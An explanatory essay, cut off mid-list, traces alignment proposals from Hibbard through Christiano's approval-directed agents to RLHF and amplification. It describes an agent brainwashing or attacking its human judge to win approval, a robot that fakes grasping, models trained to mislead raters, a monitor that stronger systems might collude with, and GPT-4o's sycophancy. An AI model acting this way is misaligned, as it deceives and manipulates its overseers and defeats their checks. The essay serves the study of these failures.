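Hibbard argued that people agree about categories well enough to understand one another, so a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them could learn the same consensus. Some cases would be ambiguous, but people are very clear that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He had written that the machine should "recognize" humans and their emotions as accurately as any human, but he accepted a correction and agreed that it was better to say it should "classify in the same way humans do".

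People do learn shared categories from a limited number of examples, so the counting argument doesn't refute Hibbard here. But a machine could learn what people mean by "human" or "happy" as a fact about the world, much as an anthropologist learns about a taboo without adopting it. If it were still rewarded for anything with an upturned mouth, knowing that people disapproved would give it no reason to stop producing such things.

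### What each side conceded in 2012

Hibbard then looked for a goal that didn't depend on reward signals from outside. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he defined what a machine values in terms of its learned model of the world. He discussed the problem with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012).

They agreed that any summary of human values a person could write would be inaccurate. Hibbard compared this with language. Linguists had spent generations writing rules, but programs based on those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real usage did better.

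Muehlhauser conceded that a machine able to destroy humanity could also learn human values, if that was a coherent task, but added that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first such machine to learn human values and maximise them to getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant. In his 2024 note on the wishes essay, Yudkowsky similarly distinguished between what a machine can understand and what somebody has to get it to want.

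Muehlhauser also doubted that anyone knew what "learn human values" meant. It wasn't clear whether people with heavily augmented brains would count as human, or whether "values" meant people's present drives or what they would want after some kind of reflection.

Hibbard replied that a machine could avoid the worst outcome without settling all this. He argued that every reasonable person gives human extinction a "maximally negative" value, so a broad range of imperfect ways to combine people's values would rule it out. Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that some philosophers would prefer a painless extinction to the world as it is. Hibbard then changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal" and withdrew the word "broad". He still thought that people generally want to live, but admitted, "I do not have a proof of a solution to the technical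 problem."

Hibbard was more worried that machines would learn the values of a rich and powerful few and serve only them. Muehlhauser shared this concern and wasn't sure whether the political problem or the technical one was harder.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) still argued that machines should learn human values statistically, but he added a defence against machines that change people to make them easier to please. The machine would judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. If it wired everyone's face into a smile, for instance, it could still count this as a disaster by the values people held beforehand. But the machine would have to predict correctly what those people would have thought of a world they had never seen.

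## 2012 to 2016: approval-directed agents and describing the judge instead of the goal

Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could write out human values in full, but argued over whether a machine could learn them from examples. A designer can also describe how to tell what is good instead of what is good. She might name a thoughtful person, say how long he may think and what he may consult, and have the machine go by his answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. Coherent extrapolated volition is an ambitious version in which the judge is a wiser humanity.

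The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote a formal version of indirect normativity in 2012, two years before Bostrom's book on superintelligence. It relied on a hypothetical process of reflection that he later called "truly outlandish". In *Approval directed agents*, he still thought indirect normativity covered the most credible proposals for giving a powerful agent a goal, but he no longer wanted the judge to evaluate whole outcomes.

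### What a judge of outcomes would have to know

For a powerful enough machine, an outcome is the entire future of the universe. A person rating that future might first need to learn more than humanity now knows and settle every open question about what kind of society people want. That much reflection could also change the person. Christiano worried that after thinking for a very long time he might care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation.

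An action is easier to judge than an outcome, because the judge only needs the information the machine has. In one of Christiano's examples, a machine has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone judging the outcome would have to find out where the diamond is, while someone judging the choice only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the machine's evidence and the time available to it. A few hours might be enough, and Christiano didn't expect a person's values or beliefs to drift far in that time.

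### Arthur and Hugh

In Christiano's proposal, a machine called Arthur works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this an approval-directed agent. As a formula, Arthur chooses

the action *a* that maximises E[R(*a*)].

R(*a*) is the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give to *a* after long consideration. E is Arthur's expectation, the average of the ratings Hugh might give, weighted by how likely Arthur thinks each is. A goal-directed agent would instead maximise E[U(outcome of *a*)], where U is an objective function.

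The Outcome Pump blew up the burning building because the explosion carried the mother a long way from it. Arthur would instead have to predict how Hugh would rate "ignite the gas main", and even a crude model of Hugh would predict a very low rating, so nobody would have to forbid explosions in advance. However, the rating covers only what Hugh can foresee. If neither of them knew about a gas leak, Hugh might approve of using a blowtorch on a jammed door.

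The words "at length" also matter, because Hugh's considered opinion may differ from his first reaction. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win, and its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests immediately. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it picks after searching through a huge number of continuations. Arthur tries to predict Hugh's opinion of the next action after a similar amount of thought.

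Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. Christiano concluded that the less able of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. A goal-directed chess program could sacrifice its queen because the sacrifice wins, even if Hugh could never see why. Arthur would make the sacrifice only if it found the move and expected Hugh to see the point eventually.

Using Arthur has three advantages over Hugh doing the work himself. Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so he can oversee many Arthurs at once while he rests. The Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can also spend far longer on each decision than would be practical in real life, with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. And he can rate much smaller decisions. If he rated a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of its final moves, he could in effect think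 hard about billions of choices a second, and the resulting program could be much smarter than he is.

The proposal needs judging to be easier than specifying, and checking to be easier than producing. It needs the first because Hugh rates actions when he can't state a rule for good ones. It needs the second for Arthur to do better than Hugh. If Hugh could recognise only the good actions he would have found with the same time and help, Arthur would save him effort but never surpass him, so Hugh must also be able to recognise good actions he couldn't have found. In his essay, Christiano doesn't separate these two differences in difficulty or measure either one.

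### A bridge that may collapse

Christiano used the example of a bridge to show that things can go badly wrong if Hugh takes the seemingly natural approach of giving the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. Arthur is considering whether to drive across the bridge. It estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. The table compares three ways of rating, with a long detour as the alternative to crossing.

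| How Hugh rates | Crossing, if the bridge is sound | Crossing, if it would collapse | Detour, if the bridge is sound | Detour, if it would collapse | Expected rating of crossing | Expected rating of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is in fact best, 0 for the other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| By how good the result is | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 1 for the best action given what Arthur knows, 0 for the other | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

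If Hugh gives a 1 to whichever action is actually best, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be best. Under this scheme, Hugh would rate a fatal mistake no lower than a wasted half-hour.

Rating by results fixes this if Hugh's ratings correctly reflect how much worse one result is than another. With these numbers, a collapse is 200 times as bad as the detour. If he rated the detour at 0.98 instead, a collapse would be only 50 times as bad and Arthur would cross. So Hugh has to judge the size of the difference, which is harder than saying which result he prefers.

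If Hugh instead rates the choice by what Arthur knew, he doesn't need such exact numbers, but he does need to know that Arthur was unsure about the bridge. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies, and that this would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking and why. Christiano also suggested that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes approve only of asking the real Hugh, even when Arthur has predicted his wishes correctly, so that Arthur would also ask when its prediction was wrong.

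### How to tell Arthur what approval means

Someone still has to write a program that defines "Hugh's rating", and Christiano considered how to do this with different kinds of AI system.

A system that answers questions in ordinary language would be the easiest to use. The program would ask the system to predict how good Hugh would rate an action, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The program would repeat this for every action and take the one with the highest expected rating. Replacing Hugh with a wiser judge would only require changing the wording of the question.

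A system at the other extreme can assign probabilities only to exact mathematical statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". The designers would then have to define Hugh and his reflection as a computation. Christiano had tried to write such definitions and was "pretty hesitant" about them, though he found it promising that any progress was possible in such an extreme case. He expected real systems to fall in between, sharing some but not all human concepts.

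The task would be harder still if the system could learn only from labelled examples. Arthur would then choose an action, record what happened and choose again. Hugh could rate any action at any time, including actions Arthur hadn't taken, and Arthur would learn to predict those ratings. Christiano gave a modest example from his own programming, where he had written a simple rule for choosing between two methods at each step of a calculation. The rule worked only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice, or to prompt him for a label when its prediction was uncertain.

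Christiano argued that Arthur, which learns from Hugh's ratings, has less reason to tamper with Hugh than an ordinary reward-seeking machine does. He gave the example of an action X that makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2. Suppose Hugh would normally give X 0.5 and a better action Y 0.6. After X, he would give them 0.7 and 0.8. A reward-seeker would receive 0.7 for doing X and 0.6 for doing Y, so it chooses X. Arthur compares the two actions as rated by the same Hugh, and so chooses Y whether or not Hugh has changed.

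This protection fails if the tampering reverses Hugh's order of preference. Suppose the real Hugh would rate "leave Hugh alone" at 0.9 and "brainwash Hugh" at 0, while a brainwashed Hugh would rate them at 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that Hugh will be brainwashed when he enters the ratings, leaving him alone has an expected rating of 0.9 × (1 − *p*) and brainwashing him has an expected rating of *p*. Brainwashing has the higher expected rating when *p* is above about 0.47. Christiano accepted that an agent's belief that it would take over could be self-fulfilling. One defence he suggested was to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action didn't happen. He called the method promising but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

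### Why Christiano expected mistakes to stay small

A machine with slightly wrong goals has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. Christiano expected approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully" instead. If Hugh, the human judge, were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, would put little effort into its work, and people would soon notice.

However, a superficial judge also misses hidden harm. If Arthur chooses from only a few ordinary actions, the result will probably be sloppy work. If it searches a very large number, the top-rated action may look excellent at a glance but conceal something terrible. Christiano allowed for the case in which Hugh deliberately approves of concealment, but Hugh could also approve of an action without noticing that it conceals anything.

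The proposal also requires its designers to decide very little in advance. A goal-directed machine might permanently keep a wrong goal, a bad method for making decisions or a strange attitude to infinite quantities. An approval-directed agent could correct any of these if Hugh approved of the correction. In an unforeseen situation, it would do what he most approved of at the time.

Christiano wanted to start with simple agents and simple judges and make both more capable together. Arthur might advise Hugh on how to define a better judge, help him with his ratings, or act as the judge for a more powerful successor. Christiano expected this to lead eventually to the kind of judgement that indirect normativity had tried to define all at once. For this to work, simple judges must approve of being replaced by more capable ones and be able to "recognize appropriate improvements".

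Recognising a better judge is much harder than recognising a good flat, because a wiser judge and a mistaken one will both sometimes disagree with Hugh. Yudkowsky's imagined Americans of 1800 would probably have rejected a judge with modern views on marriage. Christiano's answer was to change the judge gradually, because small changes are easier to predict and people would have increasingly capable assistants to help them assess each one. That makes a single disastrous handover less likely, but many small changes could still lead in the wrong direction if each judge made the same kind of mistake.

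### Whether predicted approval can replace a person

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about these ideas at length on Arbital, a website for explanations of difficult subjects. Yudkowsky preferred a cautious "genie" that takes short-term orders, tries to avoid unnecessary effects and describes its plans so that people can check them. He thought such a genie could make a burrito safely without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society.

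Christiano replied that one could turn any such genie into a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the genie would consult a person, the pseudo-genie usually acts on a prediction of the answer and only occasionally asks. He argued that if the genie was safe, the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if it made a bad prediction about a person. It would also be far more practical, since a genie that needs human orders for every medium-term decision might take an enormous amount of human effort.

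Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted this, with the caveat that the predictions would have to be accurate, not just reasonable given the evidence. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red". The person is appalled at such an obvious mistake, even though "red" was a sensible prediction given what the AI had seen. The same could happen with a new moral question if nothing in people's earlier answers shows what they will say. Yudkowsky thought this was why people should stay involved.

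Christiano also worried about small errors adding up. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each round that a person would raise some vital objection. The best single guess is always that the person won't object, so a machine that acts on its best guess never takes the objection into account. If the rounds are independent, a real person would have about a 63% chance of raising it at least once in 100 rounds, and would almost certainly raise it in 1,000. He thought a program could learn to identify instructions that a person would have even a 1% chance of vigorously objecting to. That would deal with this example if the program's estimates are accurate for rare objections in unfamiliar situations.

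Christiano's main reply was that a machine could misunderstand people without causing a catastrophe. Even the vaguest understanding of humans would let it predict that they don't want it to kill them. He pictured the correct understanding of human wishes as surrounded by a huge crater of others that were good enough. A machine anywhere in the crater would ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and its mistakes would eventually be corrected.

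According to Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that a machine might learn that people approve of whatever maximises their "utility", get that quantity slightly wrong and kill its users to maximise it. Christiano was unpersuaded, because to a human this would be a comically bad prediction. He recognised that the question was how much it seems comical only because we are humans predicting other humans. The barrels suggest that this could matter a great deal when a machine has to judge something truly new. They are less convincing as a reason to expect a machine to misjudge killing its users, because almost everything people say and do is evidence that they would object.

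They also disagreed about method. Christiano wanted to turn as much of the problem as possible into ordinary machine learning, so that experiments could show which parts were hard. Yudkowsky doubted that the experiments would settle this in time. A simple system might seem to learn perfectly what people want because its tests were just like its training, but the step to a superhuman system would still be untested. He compared building a superhuman system to building a space shuttle in which a single seal at the wrong temperature destroys the craft. He thought Christiano felt less strongly than he did that many small flaws add up to disaster, though he warned that this might be a caricature.

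### Searching for a yes

Even perfect predictions wouldn't solve the other problem Yudkowsky raised. Arthur might correctly predict that Hugh would approve a plan, and the plan might still kill Hugh. A system that searches hard for actions Hugh will approve of may find one that he approves of by mistake.

Christiano raised the same worry himself in *In defense of maximization*. He considered a system whose human operator reviews a small fraction of its actions before it takes them. The system always picks the action that would get the highest rating if reviewed. The operator wants good consequences and uses approval as a stand-in for them. The two are usually correlated, but the correlation is especially likely to fail at the extremes. The operator may misunderstand the top-rated action and believe it will have impossibly good consequences. The action may come with an argument that exploits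 human weaknesses. In an extreme case, just viewing it might compromise the operator's computer and seize control of the ratings.

Christiano didn't think this was fatal, partly because the operator approves actions rather than consequences. A machine that maximises a feature of the outcome can look for strange outcomes anywhere in the world, but Arthur can exploit the approval system only through actions that mislead or attack the judge. Elsewhere, Christiano wrote that the actions could be too small for any one to contain a whole plan for seizing control. Small actions make a single disastrous approval less likely, although a series of harmless-looking steps can still lead to an outcome that Hugh would never have agreed to.

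Christiano also wanted the operator to have help from other AI systems. Some would be about as powerful as the one under review and could point out misunderstandings or argue for a different action. Slightly weaker ones could look for faults in the rating process beforehand, which matters if an attack would do its damage before anyone could object. It isn't clear how far the operator can trust these helpers. In a more detailed version of the scheme, Christiano had included a weaker "watchdog" program to filter what the stronger systems showed the operator. He later dropped it because the stronger systems might find ways to communicate with it, and remarked that this might be a bad omen.

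His most ambitious defence was to make Arthur's thinking approval-directed as well. Arthur would take each step of its reasoning because Hugh would approve of that step, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for ways to fool him. Arthur can't choose every step this way, since predicting Hugh's opinion itself takes computation, but Christiano thought the lowest-level steps could be simple routines weaker than the judge. In *Approval directed agents*, he wrote that probably the most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without introducing goals inside it. If that isn't possible, Hugh might approve of everything Arthur does while Arthur's reasoning is aimed at getting his approval by any available means.

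### Pride and an imagined judge

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) tries to salvage the proposal without iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the method Christiano later attached to it, in which AI assistants help to strengthen the judge. The post expresses doubt that IDA would work very well but suggests that the original idea may have merit.

The argument starts from the researcher Abram Demski's 2018 analysis of wireheading, or getting a high score by tampering with whatever produces the score. A machine that maximises the output of its objective function may edit the function. A known solution is for the machine to evaluate every plan with its current function, which will usually give "edit the function" a low score. Demski suggested that approval-directed agents use the same method with people. If the present Hugh evaluates the plan to brainwash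 Hugh, he will reject it, even if he would be enthusiastic about it afterwards. Hibbard's 2014 defence takes much the same form, with a machine judging changes to people by the values they held beforehand.

Demski also saw two obstacles. A machine might need billions or trillions of evaluations, so it would have to use a learned imitation of Hugh, which might differ from him. The imitation would also share Hugh's ignorance. In the post's invented example, a machine working on nanotechnology has to decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", and the present Hugh can't rate that plan because he doesn't know what the phrase means. This is the minimum-of-abilities limit again, and it applies to every plan the machine considers.

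The post's new contribution is a comparison with human pride. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he wouldn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he was honest. The trick might impress the real Hugh later, but it appals the Hugh whom Alex imagines while deciding what to do. An imagined judge can therefore reject a plan to deceive the real one, as happens in the human brain, which is a highly intelligent system.

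The comparison makes the arrangement more believable but doesn't show that it is reliable. The author admits that Alex may still deceive Hugh if other considerations outweigh his pride. In the discussion under *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, one commenter suspected that Alex is honest partly because Hugh would turn against him if he discovered a deception. Elsewhere in the discussion, the author argued that some people sometimes live up to their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will know, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. If even a few people do this, a brain can work that way, and researchers can try to find out how.

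Another commenter asked whether the smartest people go into mathematics, where checking work is easier than producing it, because others find it hard to judge good work in philosophy or long-term strategy. If so, humans have the same limit as Arthur and don't prove that it can be overcome. The author thought this was a separate question, since someone can take pride in living up to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom could evaluate a paper on string theory. That seems right for honesty, where an imagined judge only needs to recognise a lie, but it doesn't help with the nanotechnology plan, where the judge has to understand the work.

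The commenter also suggested rewarding the machine for explaining its plans so that the simulated human, Hugh, could follow them. The machine didn't start with the idea of plasma flux resonances either, the commenter argued, so it must have built the idea from others that may be easier to understand, unless the idea is nonsense and Hugh should reject it. This might extend what Hugh can judge, but it would also reward explanations that only seem clear to him.

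The author said that the post contained no plan for aligning an AI and that it was an open question whether the comparison would lead to one. The commenter who had asked about mathematicians also saw nothing to correct an imagined judge whose approval drifts away from what is good. Alex may never learn that the real Hugh is less honest than Alex supposes. Christiano proposed having the real Hugh rate some of Arthur's actions. Hugh could then correct the imitation, but only where he understood the action well enough to see its mistake.

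## 2017 onwards: training on comparisons instead of a written goal

In Christiano's essays, Arthur mostly works from predictions of what Hugh would say. In 2017, Christiano and a team from OpenAI and DeepMind built a system that learned from what people actually said. The first aim they listed was to handle tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. They also wanted people without expertise to be able to teach the system without spending much time on it. In the published version of their paper, they report that people gave feedback on only about 0.1% of what the agent did.

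Arthur takes the single action that Hugh would rate highest after long thought, whereas the 2017 agent tries to maximise the total of its predicted ratings over time. It learns those ratings from people who spend a few seconds on each judgement. The agent is therefore an ordinary reward-maximiser, except that its objective function comes from human judgements instead of being written by hand.

### Two clips and a choice

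The method is a loop:

1. An agent acts in a simulated world, at first randomly, and a program picks out pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
2. A person watches both clips and chooses the better one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
3. A reward model, a neural network that predicts how a person would rate behaviour, adjusts its scores to fit the choices collected so far.
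4. The agent learns by trial and error to earn more predicted reward. Its behaviour changes, which supplies new clips.

Each choice took three to five seconds on average. To avoid wasting that time, the team trained three reward models on different samples of the choices and asked people to compare the pairs the models disagreed on most. The method was crude, and on some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

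People say only which clip is better, so the reward model needs a way to get from choices to numbers. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians developed in 1952 to estimate scores from paired comparisons. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards of the two clips, each added up over the whole clip, then

probability that a person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

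Suppose the predicted rewards are 2 and 1. Exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the probability that a person prefers the first is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training then adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the person picks clip 1, the penalty is 0.31. If she picks clip 2, it is 1.31, and training narrows or reverses the gap between the clips' scores.

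The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%. This allows for people sometimes pressing the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, whereas under the plain formula a person would almost never prefer a much worse clip. The adjusted model never gives either clip more than a 95% chance of being preferred.

### What people taught the robots

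The team tried the method on eight simulated robotics tasks that already had a scoring formula, which they hid from the agent and used only to grade the results. With 700 comparisons, the agent nearly matched one trained on the formula in all eight tasks. Human comparisons were between half as useful and fully as useful as comparisons that a program generated from the formula. On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons were clearly better. The evidence on human comparisons is limited, though, because each task had only one run with human feedback and a member of the team did the judging for two of them.

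For most of these tasks, contractors compared the clips using written instructions. The general instruction was to choose the clip "in which better things happen", but a guide explained what counted as better. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the centre of the body should move to the right, and height should break ties. The contractors were applying a short rule that somebody else had specified. These tasks show that people can convey a goal to a machine through comparisons, but they reveal little about whether people can recognise something they can't specify.

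The backflip is a better test. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, called it "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Members of the team taught Hopper to do backflips and land upright with 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, a few lines of code that rewarded backward rotation, with a bonus for height and some other features of the motion. The robot trained on that function did flip, but much less elegantly.

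So a backflip can be specified, and judging differs from specifying here in the time it takes and the quality of the result. The comparison covers only one attempt at a rule, and the people who found its result less elegant had trained the robot they preferred. Checking a backflip was probably also easier than producing one, since it is hard to imagine anyone working out by hand the sequence of forces that makes a one-legged robot flip.

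Results on seven Atari video games were mixed, even though people made 5,500 comparisons for each game.

- In Pong and BeamRider, comparisons generated from the true score came close to ordinary training or matched it.
- In Breakout and Space Invaders, they never caught up, though the agent improved a lot.
- In Q*bert, the agent trained by people failed to finish the first level. The team suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge.
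- In Enduro, a driving game, people did better than the standard algorithm they were competing with. That algorithm learns only after it happens to pass another car, which random driving rarely achieves, while people gave credit for getting closer.

### Why comparisons instead of scores

The team found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, especially in the robotics tasks. A likely reason is that scoring requires the judge to keep a steady scale in her head, while choosing the better of two clips doesn't. The same clumsy hop may look like a seven out of ten when the robot has been falling over for ten minutes, and like a three once it has learned to run.

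"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) tested whether a reward model learns better from the true score of each clip or from comparisons between clips. A program took the place of the human judge, so the experiment did not test how well people give either kind of feedback. In the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the true scores varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the team had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. Comparisons therefore have an advantage in some tasks even when the judge makes no mistakes.

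Comparisons also leave out how much better one outcome is than another. In Christiano's example of the bridge, Arthur chose correctly only if Hugh's ratings reflected how much worse a collapse was than a detour. If a judge always prefers a safe crossing to a detour, and a detour to a collapse, those choices give only the order of the three. The Bradley–Terry formula can estimate the size of a gap only from how often people choose the other way, so it can't estimate how much worse a collapse is if nobody ever chooses it.

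### Endless Pong and a hand that grasped nothing

In one variation, the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent trained this way on Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely. The comparisons were correct, because a program had generated them from the true score. But the early clips showed only how an untrained agent plays, so the reward model learned only part of the goal. As with Yudkowsky's smiling faces, the labelled examples did not settle what to do in other cases.

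Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns. If a judge sees the agent rallying endlessly without scoring, she can prefer a clip in which it scores, and the reward model will change. Continued feedback improves on Hibbard's original hard-wired design, but it works only if the judge can recognise when new behaviour is bad.

OpenAI's post described a case in which people couldn't tell whether a robot had succeeded. The simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged it from video. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. More feedback of the same kind would have made this worse, because each approval rewarded the robot for appearing to succeed. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They knew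 to do this because they had found out some other way that the hand was empty.

### Judging text

Developers now use the same loop to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A person reads two answers to the same question, instead of watching two clips, and picks the better one. The person can see the whole backflip in a clip, but may not be able to tell from the text that an answer is false.

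Two papers from 2026 measured how well people judge such comparisons, and neither is very reassuring. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page that asked for the explanation secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which described Lucifer himself as a planet, as specific and accurate.

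That 91% suggests that a rater's explanation is poor evidence that she had a good reason for her choice. It isn't an error rate, because an ordinary rating system records the choice when the person clicks and doesn't swap it afterwards, and someone who forgets which of two unfamiliar texts she chose may still have chosen well. A more direct worry is that participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%, though many of the pairs may have been close.

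Wu also trained reward models on labels after deliberately reversing some of them. With 10% reversed, accuracy on the standard test fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer would probably not notice. With half reversed, the labels contained no information. Choosing the top-scoring of up to 64 answers was then no better than choosing at random, as measured by a model trained on the original labels. The faulty model's scores for the chosen answers still rose as the number of answers increased, so a rising predicted reward does not show that the answers are improving.

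*RubricBench* (2026) tested how much raters depend on the criteria they receive. Two experienced raters each judged 100 pairs of answers using lists of criteria, known as rubrics. They picked the right answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% of the time with rubrics generated by a language model. The study was small and didn't test how well the raters did without a rubric. But like the 2017 contractors, they were partly recognising good answers and partly applying somebody else's specification, and they did much worse when that specification was bad.

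### Convincing people without being right

These studies measured raters on answers that had not been optimised to win their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens after a model has been trained for approval. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the story and had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right, but most people would have needed more than ten minutes to read the whole story. In the other, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it.

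For the story questions, the researchers trained one version with a reward model specific to the task and another with a general reward model, which had learned from people's choices between chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the tests that raters tended to write.

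| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' errors, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After the model was trained on the specific reward, raters' accuracy on the story questions was below chance. Raters used all their time on the stories and slightly more than before on the programs, so they were not making less effort. The trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3%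 for the untrained model's, but raters could easily see the fault only in the untrained model's program.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that much of the effect came from an unrealistic set-up. During training, the code cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length, which they estimate left 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the stories at all, so a model trained under these conditions could only learn to sound right.

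When they gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training on the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They then removed the stories but kept the newer model. Accuracy was close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task. The code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

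The original researchers replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers with limited computing power shorten texts this way. The researchers had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate busy people, who can't check a long source for every answer.

The critics are right that this wasn't standard practice done well, and the paper should have mentioned the missing text. It still supports the narrower finding that training can produce false answers that careful people believe if the reward can't distinguish true answers from plausible ones. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and when those models were wrong, they misled raters far less often. How much this matters for real chatbots depends on how often their raters can't check the answers, which is one reason researchers have looked for ways to have AI critics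 help raters.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

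The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a response. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. These are the company's own early explanations, and neither post reports an experiment that separates the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes. The explanations fit older evidence, reviewed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), that some kinds of sycophancy get stronger after RLHF, possibly because people prefer answers that affirm their views.

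Users who pressed thumbs-up liked the response and may have understood it correctly. But a response can please a user when she reads it without being good for her, and it may take weeks for her to find out. Thumbs-up ratings also differ from the comparisons of paid raters, who have less reason to enjoy flattery in an answer to somebody else's question.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They recognised that something was wrong but could not specify what, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that might have confirmed their impression. Its other tests looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to be willing in future to block a release because of such impressions,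 even when the measurements looked good.

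## 2018 onwards: amplifying the judge by splitting up the question

Training on comparisons works only if the person can tell which of two results is better. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People could approve the design and see whether it works, or they could refuse everything they don't understand and permanently give up many of the things AI could do for them.

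In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described tasks such as setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network as "beyond human scale". People may recognise a good economic policy after several years of growth, but that is far too slow for training a machine that needs thousands of judgements. The researchers proposed amplification, which strengthens a human judge by splitting a hard question into easier ones that AI assistants answer.

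### How a planner could judge a report she hasn't read

Suppose a city planner has to name the largest risks in a hundred-page design for a transit system, but has time to read only one page. Iterated amplification would train a model to help her by repeating four steps:

1. The planner thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help, such as whether the budget covers maintenance. A copy of the current model answers it. She can then ask more questions, each of which can depend on the earlier answers.
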